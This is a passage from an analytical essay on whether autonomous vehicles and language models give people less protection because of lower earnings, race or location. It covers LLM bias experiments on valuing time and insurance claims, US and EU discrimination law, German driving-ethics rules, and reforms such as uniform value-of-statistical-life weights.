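Models come closer to the logic of damages when researchers ask them to put a price on lost time. He, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, told five models that a user's appointment could be delayed by an hour in return for a payment. Apart from the payment, which rose in steps from $1 to $25, they varied only the user's country, across 193 countries. The price of the hour was the payment at which the model switched from refusing to accepting.

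The last column gives R², the share of the variation between countries that average income explains.

| Model | Average price, Europe | Average price, Africa | R² with mean income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $20.70 | $13.10 | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $6.60 | $2.30 | 0.82 |
| GLM-5.2 | $6.30 | $1.10 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $8.80 | $4.60 | 0.39 |
| Mistral Large 3 | $18.50 | $16.50 | 0.24 |

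All five models set the highest price for Europe, and four set the lowest for Africa. For DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a country's mean income explains more than 80 per cent of the variation in its prices. The other three models are much less consistent. With one wording of the question, Mistral Large 3 gave $25 for every country, and He et al. excluded those answers from its R² calculation. The $25 ceiling may also hide some of the differences between countries.

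*Valuing Time in Silicon* (2025) reports a similar pattern between individuals. GPT-4o put a higher price on an hour of travel when the researchers described the traveller as a man or as having a higher income. On average, the price was about 30 per cent of the traveller's hourly income, only slightly above the figure for people.

Some variation is defensible, as He and colleagues point out, because wages and the real cost of a delay differ between countries. But the variation creates the same incentive as unequal damages. Suppose an airline has to delay either an African or a European passenger and will pay whatever that passenger's AI assistant accepts. If both assistants use GLM-5.2's average prices, delaying the African passenger costs $1.10 and delaying the European passenger costs $6.30. The airline saves money by always delaying the African passenger, even if it has no interest in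 where either passenger comes from.

In the experiments on lives, the questions didn't mention money and the models favoured the poor. In the experiments on time, which asked about compensation, the answers tended to follow income. This contrast fits the idea that the unit of measurement matters, but it is only suggestive because the experiments used different models and methods.

### Models that handle claims

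No published study seems to have tested how language models estimate injury damages for claimants who differ only in race, sex or job. The nearest experiment concerns damaged vehicles. Huang and colleagues gave six models 1,388 insurance claims with photographs and vehicle details, and asked whether each claim was eligible, how severe the damage was and how much was payable. They varied the claimant's recorded gender (male, female, non-binary or not specified), whether the prompt included a name, and whether it included a written account of the accident, for a total of 133,248 evaluations.

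With all the information present, none of the models treated men and women significantly differently. Three models showed significant gender differences under some conditions, nearly all involving claimants recorded as non-binary or not specified. The worst was GPT-4o, which gave claimants with no specified gender between $128 and $288 more when the name was included. Without the name, that difference disappeared and non-binary claimants did better than men. The other three models showed no significant differences under any condition.

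This is mildly reassuring about sex, but the cost of repairing a dented door doesn't depend on who owns the car. An injury claim gives a model far more room to use the claimant's identity, because someone has to predict what the claimant would have earned. The closest evidence on this comes from salary questions. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares three models' answers for Black and white people, and for women and men, on medical, legal and salary questions. The largest racial gap in the salary answers was 8 per cent, from OLMo-2. GPT-5.2's salary figures for Black people ranged from 0.1 per cent below those for white people to 1.8 per cent above.

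These gaps are much smaller than the one between the two fast-food managers, where tables split by race put the Black man's lost earnings about 20 per cent below the white man's. They are also unreliable, because in 16 of the 18 combinations of model, task and trait, their direction depended on how the prompt signalled the person's race or sex. A model that avoids racial gaps when suggesting a salary might still produce one if a lawyer asked it to use tables split by race.

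Models might also tie awards more closely to earnings just by applying the law strictly. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT with human judges on a car-accident case in which the judge had to decide which state's law applied. Kansas law capped noneconomic damages. The law required 46 per cent of the judges to apply the cap, but only 31 per cent did. GPT applied it whenever the law required it and never otherwise. *Silicon Formalism* suggests that the judges wanted to do justice to a badly injured plaintiff. A strict model would have applied the cap more often than they did, which would have widened the ratio between high and low earners' payouts.

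A proper test of damages would give a model the same medical file many times, changing only the claimant's race, sex or job, and ask for economic and noneconomic damages separately. Higher economic damages for a surgeon than for a porter would be consistent with the law. Higher damages for the surgeon's pain would be harder to defend, because the injury is the same.

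## Whether protecting high earners counts as discrimination

If an auditor found that a fleet's cars left less room for people with smaller claims, a court deciding whether this was discrimination would look at how the software produced the difference. The software might use a race- or sex-based table, each person's own earnings, or a proxy, such as location, that engineers had fitted to past payouts. The court would also look at the victim's relationship to the operator, because American discrimination law protects employees and tenants much better than passers-by.

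### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Software that uses a race- or sex-based table does this even if the figures are accurate. In *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a pension scheme that charged women about 15 per cent more than men because women live longer on average. The Court accepted that difference but still found sex discrimination, because the law protects individuals and many women die younger than the average man. An employer that gave women older vans because a worklife table made their claims smaller would face the same objection.

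A rule has a disparate impact when it doesn't mention a protected trait but burdens one group more than another. *Illinois Enacts Laws Codifying Disparate Impact and Requiring Jury Duty Pay* (Christlieb, Topic and colleagues, 2026) describes the leading case, *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high-school diploma and passes in aptitude tests, which disproportionately excluded Black workers. It had not shown that these requirements were closely enough related to doing the job well, and the Supreme Court held that they violated Title VII, the federal law against discrimination at work.

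Basing a software decision on each person's own earnings is not disparate treatment, because income is generally not a protected trait in American law. Some states protect "source of income", but this means how people support themselves, not how much they have. A victim would therefore have to argue disparate impact, on the grounds that women and Black people earn less on average and so receive less protection on average.

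The same is true of location. In the earlier example, the car hit 15 people per billion passes in the richer district, Hill, and 22.5 in Docks. Suppose equal numbers of people walk in each district, and 20 per cent of those in Hill and 60 per cent of those in Docks are Black. The average risk is then 20.6 per billion passes for Black pedestrians and 17.5 for everyone else. The risk is 18 per cent higher for Black pedestrians, although the car treats a Black person and a white person on the same street identically.

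A company that learned of this difference and kept the software would not necessarily be liable for disparate treatment. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a case about the Constitution's equal protection guarantee, the Supreme Court required proof that a government had acted because of the effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. Keeping the software to save money looks like acting in spite of the effect. An email showing that engineers had chosen location because it correlated with race would be much stronger evidence of disparate treatment.

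An unequal effect can also be lawful if the operator has a good enough reason for the rule. Kully (2026), in *Illinois Prohibits Disparate Impact Discrimination*, describes a test that the federal housing department has used. The policy must be necessary for a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest, and there must be no less discriminatory way to serve that interest.

Suppose a landlord uses a model trained on settlements to decide which flats to clear of lead paint first. If the landlord claims the aim is to prevent injuries, the landlord should lose, because a model trained on injuries would do that better. If the aim is to pay less compensation, the case would depend on whether saving money on damages is a legitimate reason to leave some children with the paint for longer. The test doesn't settle that question, though a court might well decide that it isn't.

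### Why a pedestrian may have no claim

Federal discrimination statutes cover particular fields, such as jobs, housing, lending and programmes that receive federal money. The table shows how they apply to four people who might be at risk.

| Person at risk | Software uses a race-based table | Software uses earnings or location, with an unequal racial effect |
|---|---|---|
| Employee driving the firm's van | Unlawful under Title VII | Private claim possible under Title VII |
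| Tenant in a flat with lead paint | Unlawful under the Fair Housing Act | Private claim possible under the Fair Housing Act |
| Pedestrian near a federally funded city bus | Unlawful under Title VI, and very probably unconstitutional | No federal claim without proof of intent |
| Pedestrian near a private delivery van | Probably no federal discrimination claim | Probably no federal discrimination claim |

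The pedestrian near the van isn't the operator's employee, tenant, borrower or customer, so discrimination laws that cover only those relationships don't apply. The constitutional argument against the tables applies to governments, not private firms. A lawyer might try the Civil Rights Act of 1866, which guarantees everyone the same legal protection for their safety, but courts disagree about how far that guarantee applies to private companies.

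A pedestrian hit by the van can still sue for negligence. The court would consider whether the van drove with reasonable care, not whether it drove more carefully on another street. The many people who faced the extra risk but escaped injury would have no claim.

The city bus comes under Title VI, which forbids race discrimination by anyone who receives federal money. Until 2026, the U.S. Department of Transportation's rules also barred recipients from using methods, or choosing sites for facilities, that had a discriminatory effect. A bus agency whose software left less room in Black neighbourhoods could have broken those rules without intending to discriminate. Federal Register's *Rescinding Portions of Department of Transportation's Title VI Regulations* (2026) records that the department removed them on June 11, 2026, and now acts only against intentional discrimination. The Supreme Court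 had already held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private people could not sue to enforce such rules, so residents have lost only the chance that the department would act on their behalf.

### The 2025 order and the states' response

The department was carrying out Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025), which President Trump signed on April 23, 2025. The order makes it federal policy to end disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and directs agencies to give low priority to enforcing such liability. It also directs the Attorney General to look for grounds for federal law to override state laws that impose it.

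Other agencies have followed. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports a similar change for schools in July 2026, and KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) discusses one for health care. In June 2026 the Justice Department advised the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal employment regulator, that its disparate-impact guidelines were unconstitutional. By October the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

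A president can't repeal a statute, however, and Congress wrote disparate-impact rules into Title VII in 1991. Christlieb and colleagues note that private plaintiffs can still bring these claims, although the EEOC has declined to investigate them. The Supreme Court may soon change the law. On October 19, 2026, it agreed to hear *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education*, which PRRAC (2026), a civil rights research group, describes as a dispute over a Maryland county's race-neutral admissions policies. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* suggests the ruling could affect how disparate-impact claims work in employment.

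The order's main argument is that disparate-impact liability forces businesses to consider race and "engage in racial balancing". This is a reasonable worry about hiring, where an employer might adopt an unofficial quota to avoid being sued. It is a much weaker objection in the case of a car trained on settlements to weigh harm, because engineers could retrain the car on injuries without knowing anybody's race. The worry would apply if they instead set the gap on each street by the race of its residents, which would itself be disparate treatment.

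Several states have moved in the opposite direction. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg lists California, New York and New Jersey as states that had already written disparate impact into their law. Illinois joined them with Senate Bill 3777, which takes effect on June 1, 2027. According to LegiScan's *IL SB3777* (2026), the final votes were 72 to 38 in the House and 41 to 14 in the Senate, and the governor signed the bill on July 31, 2026.

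The Illinois General Assembly's bill, now called the *Civil Rights Safeguard Act*, treats discrimination as unlawful "whether by purpose or effect". It covers jobs, credit and public accommodations, meaning businesses and services open to the public. Illinois already had similar protection in housing. A robotaxi passenger might be able to use the Act if the company's software sent the worst cars to Black neighbourhoods. A pedestrian would struggle to rely on it, because someone crossing the road is not trying to use the robotaxi's services. The Act's protected traits don't include income, and its definition of age generally starts at 40, so it wouldn't help a child if the software gave them too little room.

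### The European Union and the German rule

EU law bans both disparate treatment, which it calls direct discrimination, and disparate impact, which it calls indirect discrimination. Its rules on race cover work, education, social protection, and goods and services, including housing. Its rules on sex cover a narrower range. As in the United States, income is not a protected characteristic under the main directives, and a pedestrian may fall outside the fields they cover.

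Within those fields, two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice would make unequal care harder to defend. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court struck down an exception that had let insurers set different premiums and benefits for men and women when statistics supported the difference. *CHEZ* (2015) concerned a Bulgarian electricity company that had placed meters about six metres up in a mostly Roma district, but at a normal height elsewhere, because of alleged tampering. The Court held that treating a whole district this way could be discrimination, and that a shopkeeper there who was not Roma could also complain. By that reasoning, a white resident of Docks could challenge a service that treated the district worse because most of its residents were Black.

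Rules written for automated vehicles apply more directly to pedestrians. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), 14 experts appointed by the German transport minister, drew up 20 rules. The ninth prohibits "any distinction based on personal features" when an accident is unavoidable, and lists age, gender, and physical or mental constitution. It also forbids offsetting one victim against another, though under the rule general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. In TUM's *World’s first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist on the commission, was asked whether a car should hit a child or an older person. He said it should not decide by personal characteristics, because human dignity is inviolable.

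The commission's report was only advice, though Bird & Bird's *Guidance notes on automated driving published* suggested that it might guide German courts on liability. Germany's parliament made a similar rule binding in 2021. The Road Traffic Act now requires a vehicle with an autonomous driving function to give no extra weight to personal features when it can't avoid endangering one human life or another. A 2022 EU regulation on approving fully automated vehicles contains much the same requirement.

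The commission doesn't list income among its examples of personal features, but it plainly is one. In *Tod durch Algorithmus* ("Death by Algorithm"), von Ungern-Sternberg (2020) describes the underlying concern that a state that permits algorithmic choices between lives could seem to approve of valuing them unequally. Ranking people by their earnings would give that impression.

Location is harder to fit under the rule because it describes a street, not a person. The rule also applies only when the car can't avoid endangering somebody. But the cars in Hill and Docks leave different gaps on ordinary days, when they could easily pass everyone safely, and most of the unequal risk would build up during this routine driving. The commission's fifth rule covers routine driving. It calls for cars to pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users, but it doesn't require the risk to be equal.

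### The moral argument

Unequal care can be wrong even where no statute forbids it. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Everyone near a road has an equal claim that other people should not endanger them.
2. Damages for lost earnings replace income. They don't measure the worth of the victim's life.
3. A difference that has no bearing on people's claims to safety can't justify giving them different care.
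4. So an operator should not take more care around someone because that person's damages would be higher.

The equal claim in the first premise is a claim to equal consideration, which doesn't require a car to leave everyone the same gap. It can slow down more for a cyclist than for someone in a lorry, because a collision would hurt the cyclist more. The premise is most plausible for pedestrians, who don't choose the risk or share in the operator's profits.

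The second premise follows from what courts are trying to do, but the loss of income is still a real harm to the victim. The best defence of the premise is that damages already compensate for this loss. Suppose the surgeon receives $3 million, the porter receives $1 million, and each sum fully replaces the lost pay. Both are left with the same pain and the same disability, so the surgeon has no greater need of protection. This defence weakens when damages fall short, for example because the driver has too little insurance to cover the surgeon's claim. But many low earners never claim, so shortfalls in compensation are not a general reason to favour high earners.

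Critics are most likely to attack the third premise. They can point out that all precaution depends on some measure of loss, and that without one, a car would take as much care around a parked bicycle as around a cyclist. This is true, but the argument is only against measuring loss by earnings, and the severity of the injury is another possible measure. An economist could answer that the surgeon's lost output is also a loss to everyone else, which leads back to the dispute about efficiency.

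A stronger reply is that the money a rule saves could pay for more safety, and the example of the two districts shows how. The table adds the costs of delay and claims, based on an assumed billion passes in each district.

| Policy | People hit in Hill | People hit in Docks | Extra cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps based on each district's settlements | 15 | 22.5 | None |
| Equal gaps | 18 | 18 | $300,000 |
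| Settlement-based gaps, each 15 cm wider | 12.2 | 18.3 | $300,000 |
| Equal gaps, each 15 cm wider | 14.6 | 14.6 | $600,000 |

Equal gaps cost $300,000 more than settlement-based gaps. If the firm kept the settlement-based gaps and spent the $300,000 on widening them all, it would hit almost six fewer people in Hill than with equal gaps, and Docks would be barely worse off. Anyone who still insists on equal gaps has to explain why almost six more people in Hill should be hurt for the sake of equality.

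But a firm that minimises its costs won't widen the gaps, because by its own calculation the extra room isn't worth the delay. It will keep the money, and Docks will stay at 22.5. Such a firm therefore has no reason to adopt the policy defended in the reply. Equal gaps with the extra 15 centimetres would cost only three-hundredths of a cent more per pass than the cheapest policy, so it's hard to argue that the firm can't afford both equality and more safety.

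High earners may also support more dependants, but earnings are a poor guide to how many dependants someone has or how much they would suffer if that person died. A porter may have three children and a surgeon none, and a family with no savings may be hurt more by losing a small wage than a rich family by losing a large one. Anyone who thinks dependants should affect how well someone is protected would have to count them, which would mean giving people without dependants less protection.

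The argument applies however the software arrives at the difference, but some operators are more to blame than others. Using a race-based table is the worst, because it makes past discrimination against a group a reason to expose its members to more danger. Using each person's own earnings avoids that insult, but somebody still has to decide that poorer people will get less care. Engineers who trained a model on settlements may not have known what it had learned. They deserve little blame until an audit reveals it, but after that they would be choosing to keep the model. American law's focus on intent is a reasonable way to decide whom to punish, but the person in Docks faces the same extra risk whatever anybody intended.

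### Two hard examples

Suppose the residents of Hill pay the fleet to leave a 3-metre gap in their streets. The risk there falls to 7.5 per billion passes, while the risk in Docks stays at 18, the same as with equal gaps. Richer people are now safer, but the arrangement isn't wrong under this argument, because the fleet is paid for the extra care and nobody in Docks loses any protection. This suggests that everyone has an equal claim to a decent minimum of safety from the operator, and that people may add to it at their own expense. The objection that safety shouldn't depend on wealth is mainly a complaint about unequal incomes. The arrangement would become wrong if the cars drove faster through Docks to make up the lost time, or if the city paid for Hill's extra safety out of everyone's taxes without a better reason than the residents' wealth.

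The second example is a car that gives children more room than adults. Nobody knows what a child will earn, but hardly anyone would accept that as a reason to take less care. If a child is three times as likely as an adult to step into the road, the car in the earlier example would need to give the child about 80 centimetres more room to bring the child's risk down to the adult's. The larger gap fits the first premise because it makes the risks equal.

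It is less clear whether the car should go further and make children safer than adults, because they have more of their lives ahead of them. That would treat age as a measure of how much a death matters, which the German commission rejects for unavoidable accidents. This reason for favouring children has nothing to do with earnings, though, and would apply equally to the porter's daughter and the surgeon's.

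## Weighing harms without using earnings

An operator that stops ranking people by the size of their claims still has to weigh one injury against another, and injuries against delay. It can do this by giving its software weights that don't depend on earnings. Courts and legislatures could also change how much the operator pays for each injury, so that minimising liability no longer favours high earners.

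### One price for each grade of injury

Transport agencies already use a scale that ignores the victim's own earnings. It starts from the value of a statistical life (VSL), the sum a society will spend to prevent one expected death. In *Valuing Black and Female Lives*, the law professor Catherine Sharkey gives an example in which the average American would pay $900 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death. Ten thousand such people would pay $9 million to prevent one expected death, so the VSL is $9 million. Sharkey says the best estimates come from the extra pay workers accept for slightly more dangerous jobs.

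The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), with figures updated in March 2026, gives a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $14.2 million for 2025. To value injuries, FMCSA, the department's truck and bus regulator, multiplies the VSL by a fraction that depends on severity. The fractions below come from its *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025). The examples come from Goodall's *Risk Management* (2017), a talk on applying these methods to automated vehicles.

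| Grade | Example | Fraction of VSL | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | Shallow cut | 0.003 | $43,000 |
| 2, moderate | Broken breastbone | 0.047 | $667,000 |
| 3, serious | Open fracture of the upper arm | 0.105 | $1.49 million |
| 4, severe | Perforated windpipe | 0.266 | $3.78 million |
| 5, critical | Ruptured liver with loss of tissue | 0.593 | $8.42 million |
| 6, maximum | Severed aorta | 1 | $14.2 million |

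On this scale a death always counts for more than a disability, whereas a compensation scheme can make the death cheaper. FMCSA adds medical bills, lost productivity and other economic costs to these values, using the average for each grade of injury. A designer who replaced average productivity with local wages would make the values depend on earnings again.

Suppose a collision with the van in the narrow street would cause a grade 4 injury. The expected cost is $76 if the van passes closer to the surgeon and $113 if it passes closer to the porter, so it passes closer to the surgeon. When it minimised expected liability, it passed closer to the porter. The new choice removes the porter's risk of 3 in 100,000 and gives the surgeon a risk of 2 in 100,000, which she had avoided only because her claim was larger.

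### Who gains and who loses

In the two-district example, past settlements gave a collision a weight of $480,000 in Hill and $320,000 in Docks. The table shows what happens with other weights, again with a billion passes in each district. If the injuries that kept people off work for half a year are grade 3 and the disabling ones grade 4, the weight in the last row is four-fifths of $1.49 million plus one-fifth of $3.78 million, or about $1.95 million.

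| Weight on a collision | People hit in Hill | People hit in Docks | Extra cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each district's past settlements | 15 | 22.5 | None |
| Past settlements, but never less than $400,000 | 15 | 18 | $170,000 |
| $400,000 in both districts | 18 | 18 | $300,000 |
| $1.95 million in both districts | 3.7 | 3.7 | $11.7 million |

Unlike a uniform weight at the average settlement, the floor in the second row helps Docks without hurting anyone in Hill. It is also cheaper, but people in Docks still face 20 per cent more risk. In the narrow street, any floor above $2 million would move the van to the surgeon's side.

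The weights in the last row protect everybody much better, mainly because they are higher and only partly because they are uniform. The firm pays about $390,000 for each injury it prevents, on a scale that values the average injury at $1.95 million. A firm could therefore use uniform weights and still take far too little care if it set them at the level of past settlements.

### Leaving money out

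A designer who doesn't want to price injuries could use physical severity alone, as some published driving planners do. This is enough to choose between the surgeon's side and the porter's, where the only question is which path does less harm. To set how much a car slows down, the designer must also decide how much delay is worth accepting to avoid an injury. Goodall quotes government figures for 2015 of $14.10 for an hour of local travel and $9.6 million for a death, which imply that preventing one expected death justifies about 680,000 hours of delay. A planner without prices also needs a ratio like this, and a badly chosen one is harder to spot when it isn't stated in dollars.

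A decision by the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) shows the risk of no longer putting a money value on a harm while still counting the cost of preventing it. On January 12, 2026, the agency released a rule on pollution from gas turbines. *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026), from Harvard's Environmental & Energy Law Program, reports that the EPA said it would stop putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, which had included avoided premature deaths. The agency argued that its earlier estimates had given "a false sense of precision". It said it would keep quantifying emissions and return to money values once it had enough confidence in its models.

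An EPA spokesperson said in Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026) that not monetising a health effect is different from not valuing it. In principle, an official can consider deaths that don't appear in a total. But Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* notes that the agency still put dollar figures on industry's costs and discussed their uncertainty in only six lines. Kip Viscusi, an economist who helped develop the government's use of the value of a statistical life (VSL), told the Associated Press in a report carried by Newsday that a zero value for expected lives saved was "unprecedented".

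Leaving harms unpriced can change which policies look worthwhile. In September 2026 the EPA rolled back greenhouse gas standards for power plants. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that the health benefits lost to extra air pollution are worth more than double the agency's estimated savings. An official may still consider unpriced harms, but a harm with no weight in a program's cost function has no effect on its decisions.

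### Equal prices or equal risks

Uniform weights produced equal risks in Hill and Docks only because safety cost the same in both. Suppose Docks is busier, so that leaving an extra metre there costs 2 cents in delay instead of 1. With a weight of $400,000 everywhere, the car hits 18 people per billion passes in Hill and 36 in Docks.

*Promoting Equity through Equitable Risk Tradeoffs* argues that fairness in regulation should focus on the rate at which policies trade money for safety. By that standard, the car treats the districts fairly, because it will spend the same amount in each to prevent an injury. An operator that wants equal risks has to add a constraint. The cheapest way to equalise them here results in 27 people being hit per billion passes in each district. This moves nine injuries from Docks to Hill without preventing any, and adds about $1.2 million in delay.

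Equalising risk can increase the number of injuries. In the narrow street, the van could pass closer to the surgeon 60 per cent of the time and closer to the porter 40 per cent of the time. Each would then face a risk of 1.2 in 100,000, making their combined risk 2.4 in 100,000, compared with 2 in 100,000 if the van always took the safer path. A limit on any one person's risk seems a better addition to uniform weights than strict equality, because a car can't meet the limit by making somebody else less safe.

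### Changing what the operator pays

Blended tables are the smallest legal change. Dominioni calculates rough lifetime earnings for four two-year-olds from average incomes in 2015 and a 35-year working life:

| Child | Lost earnings |
|---|---|
| White boy | $2,115,680 |
| Black boy | $1,359,610 |
| White girl | $1,269,625 |
| Black girl | $1,074,850 |

A blended table would give all four the same figure. Dominioni also supports blending on psychological grounds, because people tend to see members of other groups as more alike than they are, so a group figure may anchor a judge's estimate of what an individual lost. But the surgeon and the porter have pay records, so the van's costs would stay at $60 and $30.

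Sharkey proposes a larger change, using the agencies' uniform VSL to calculate damages for wrongful death. At $14.2 million per death, the operator would pay the same for the surgeon's death as for the porter's. Lost earnings for the hypothetical ten-year-old came to $938,000, about one-fifteenth of that. Sharkey argues that awards based on earnings deter fatal accidents too weakly, and least of all where the victims are Black or female, and that a uniform figure would correct both faults.

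The drawback is that families would receive far more than their financial loss. Businesses would pass on the cost, so customers would in effect be buying more insurance than they want. Sharkey accepts this in order to give everyone equal protection. The proposal also covers only deaths, so in the narrow street case, where the injury is disabling, courts would have to adopt the injury fractions too.

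Pressman distinguishes compensating for past harm from deterring future harm, which helps with the problem of overpayment. If damages are meant to compensate, leaving out the dead person's own lost happiness may be no mistake, because nobody can compensate the dead. But leaving it out gives potential wrongdoers too little reason to prevent the next death. The two aims need different sums, so one payment from wrongdoer to victim can't always satisfy both.

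### Separating the charge from the compensation

Shavell would separate them by having injurers pay the state. In his example, two travellers in automated cars collide and each loses $25,000. If each car's manufacturer compensates the other traveller, the manufacturers recover the money through mileage fees, and each traveller bears only $25,000 of the $50,000 total loss. If the manufacturers pay the state instead, each traveller bears their own $25,000 loss as well as the fee, and so has the right incentive to choose a safer car and travel less.

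Shavell is concerned with the number of accidents rather than equality between victims, but the same separation could also remove the incentive to target low earners. Suppose an operator pays $2 million into a public fund for every disabling injury, and the fund pays the surgeon $3 million or the porter $1 million, which is what each would lose. The van's expected cost is now $40 on the surgeon's side and $60 on the porter's, so it takes the safer path. In the original two-district example, a charge of $400,000 per victim would lead the car to hit 18 people in each district, and the fund would take in and pay out about $14.4 million.

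The scheme would need protection against private deals. The porter would get $1 million from the fund while the operator paid $2 million, so both would gain if the operator gave him $1.5 million directly. Injuring a porter would then again cost the operator less than injuring someone who earns more. The state could prevent this by charging operators for every injury that the police or a hospital reports, including those that lead to a settlement or to no claim. This would also stop operators from saving money when poorer victims don't claim, though some injuries would still go unreported.

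### Correcting biased awards

None of these reforms deals with juries that undervalue some people's pain. Courts could use Gilboa's tables of racial gaps in pain-and-suffering awards to adjust for this. If Black plaintiffs were awarded $80,000 on average and white plaintiffs $100,000 for comparable injuries, a court could multiply a Black plaintiff's award by 1.25, raising $200,000 to $250,000. Courts could also show jurors the tables as a warning. Gilboa thinks jurors who underestimate an injury may also, without meaning to, demand less care from whoever caused it.

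A multiplier corrects awards only on average, so it would overpay a plaintiff whose jury had no bias. It also makes an award depend openly on race, which would invite a constitutional challenge. Calculating reliable ratios would require far better data on awards than researchers have. An engineer could apply a similar correction to training data, for example by multiplying every settlement in Docks by 1.5 to match those in Hill. But working out the multiplier requires evidence that the injuries were equally severe, and an engineer with that evidence could train the model on injuries directly.

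### Income and age inside the VSL

The VSL depends partly on income. The U.S. Department of Transportation's figure rose from $9.1 million for 2012 to $14.2 million for 2025 because the department adjusts it for both prices and real incomes. Estimates also differ by race and sex. Sharkey cites work by Viscusi that puts the VSL at $15 million for white workers and $7.2 million for Black workers, and at $18.8 million for white men and $9.4 million for white women. A firm that used a separate estimate for each neighbourhood would recreate the gap between Hill and Docks. Agencies avoid this by using one figure for everybody.

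Some scholars object that a uniform figure can make poorer people pay more for safety than it is worth to them. Sharkey replies that the people who benefit from a policy often don't bear its full cost. The objection is especially weak for pedestrians, who pay nothing directly when a van slows down, but stronger for passengers, whose fares would rise. Uniform national figures also still differ between countries, which could affect where a manufacturer repairs a fault first.

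How age should count is harder to settle. *Dead Children* (2011) argues that a legal system designed to deter accidents should demand twice as much care for children as for adults, and award twice the damages. Solum's *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year* (2026) reports new estimates of $600,000 to $800,000 for each year of life. At $700,000 a year and the same 3 per cent interest rate, if the porter has 55 years left and the surgeon 23, his death would count as $18.7 million and hers as $11.5 million. Valuing years instead of lives would favour the porter, but only because he is younger.

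The U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission's 2024 guidance set the value of a statistical life for under-18s at about $26 million, twice the adult figure. The commission withdrew the guidance on February 24, 2026 and returned to one value for all ages (Federal Register, 2026). It said the evidence came from only four surveys, including ones of parents in Milan and Orlando, and that none of them concerned product accidents. It also objected that a person's value would halve at 18. A 2025 executive order had brought the commission under the White House budget office's guidance.

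The notice gives good reasons not to double the figure, but the limited evidence for a higher value doesn't show that parents value their children's safety no more than their own. In a car, doubling the weight given to a child's safety would halve the child's risk under the formula used for Hill and Docks.

### The Ford Pinto

People can find a cost-benefit analysis callous even when it treats every death alike. Goodall warns engineers that cost-benefit analysis "often horrifies the public". In the 1970s, Ford analysed whether to change a design that could let the Pinto's rear-mounted fuel tank catch fire. According to *Pricing Lives*, the Cato Institute's review of a book by Viscusi, Ford valued each burn death at $200,000, a figure that reflected damages in wrongful death cases. It calculated that the change would cost three times as much as the harm it would prevent. The analysis didn't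 distinguish between rich and poor victims, but it still became a symbol of corporate indifference.

Viscusi argues that the price was too low. If preventing deaths had been the only benefit, any figure above $600,000 per death would have justified the change. In *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015), he argues that companies should use the VSL and that the law should protect companies that do a serious analysis. Otherwise, a firm may learn from Ford's experience to avoid writing such calculations down, which would make a hidden earnings weight harder to find. But complete protection would be a mistake, because it could shelter a firm that had deliberately chosen a low figure or varied it by neighbourhood.

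### The cost of acting alone

A firm that adopts uniform weights while courts still award unequal damages takes on a cost its rivals can avoid. If it sets the weights at the average settlement, the disadvantage is only 0.015 cents a pass. If it uses the transport department's values, its combined cost of delay and claims rises by $11.7 million, or 28 per cent. Rivals could use that difference to offer faster or cheaper rides, and passengers could not easily see the added danger to pedestrians.

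Regulators could remove this disadvantage by requiring every fleet to use the same minimum weights and checking those weights before approving the software. With a uniform charge for each injury, they would need to inspect the code less, because a firm minimising its own costs would choose equal weights anyway.
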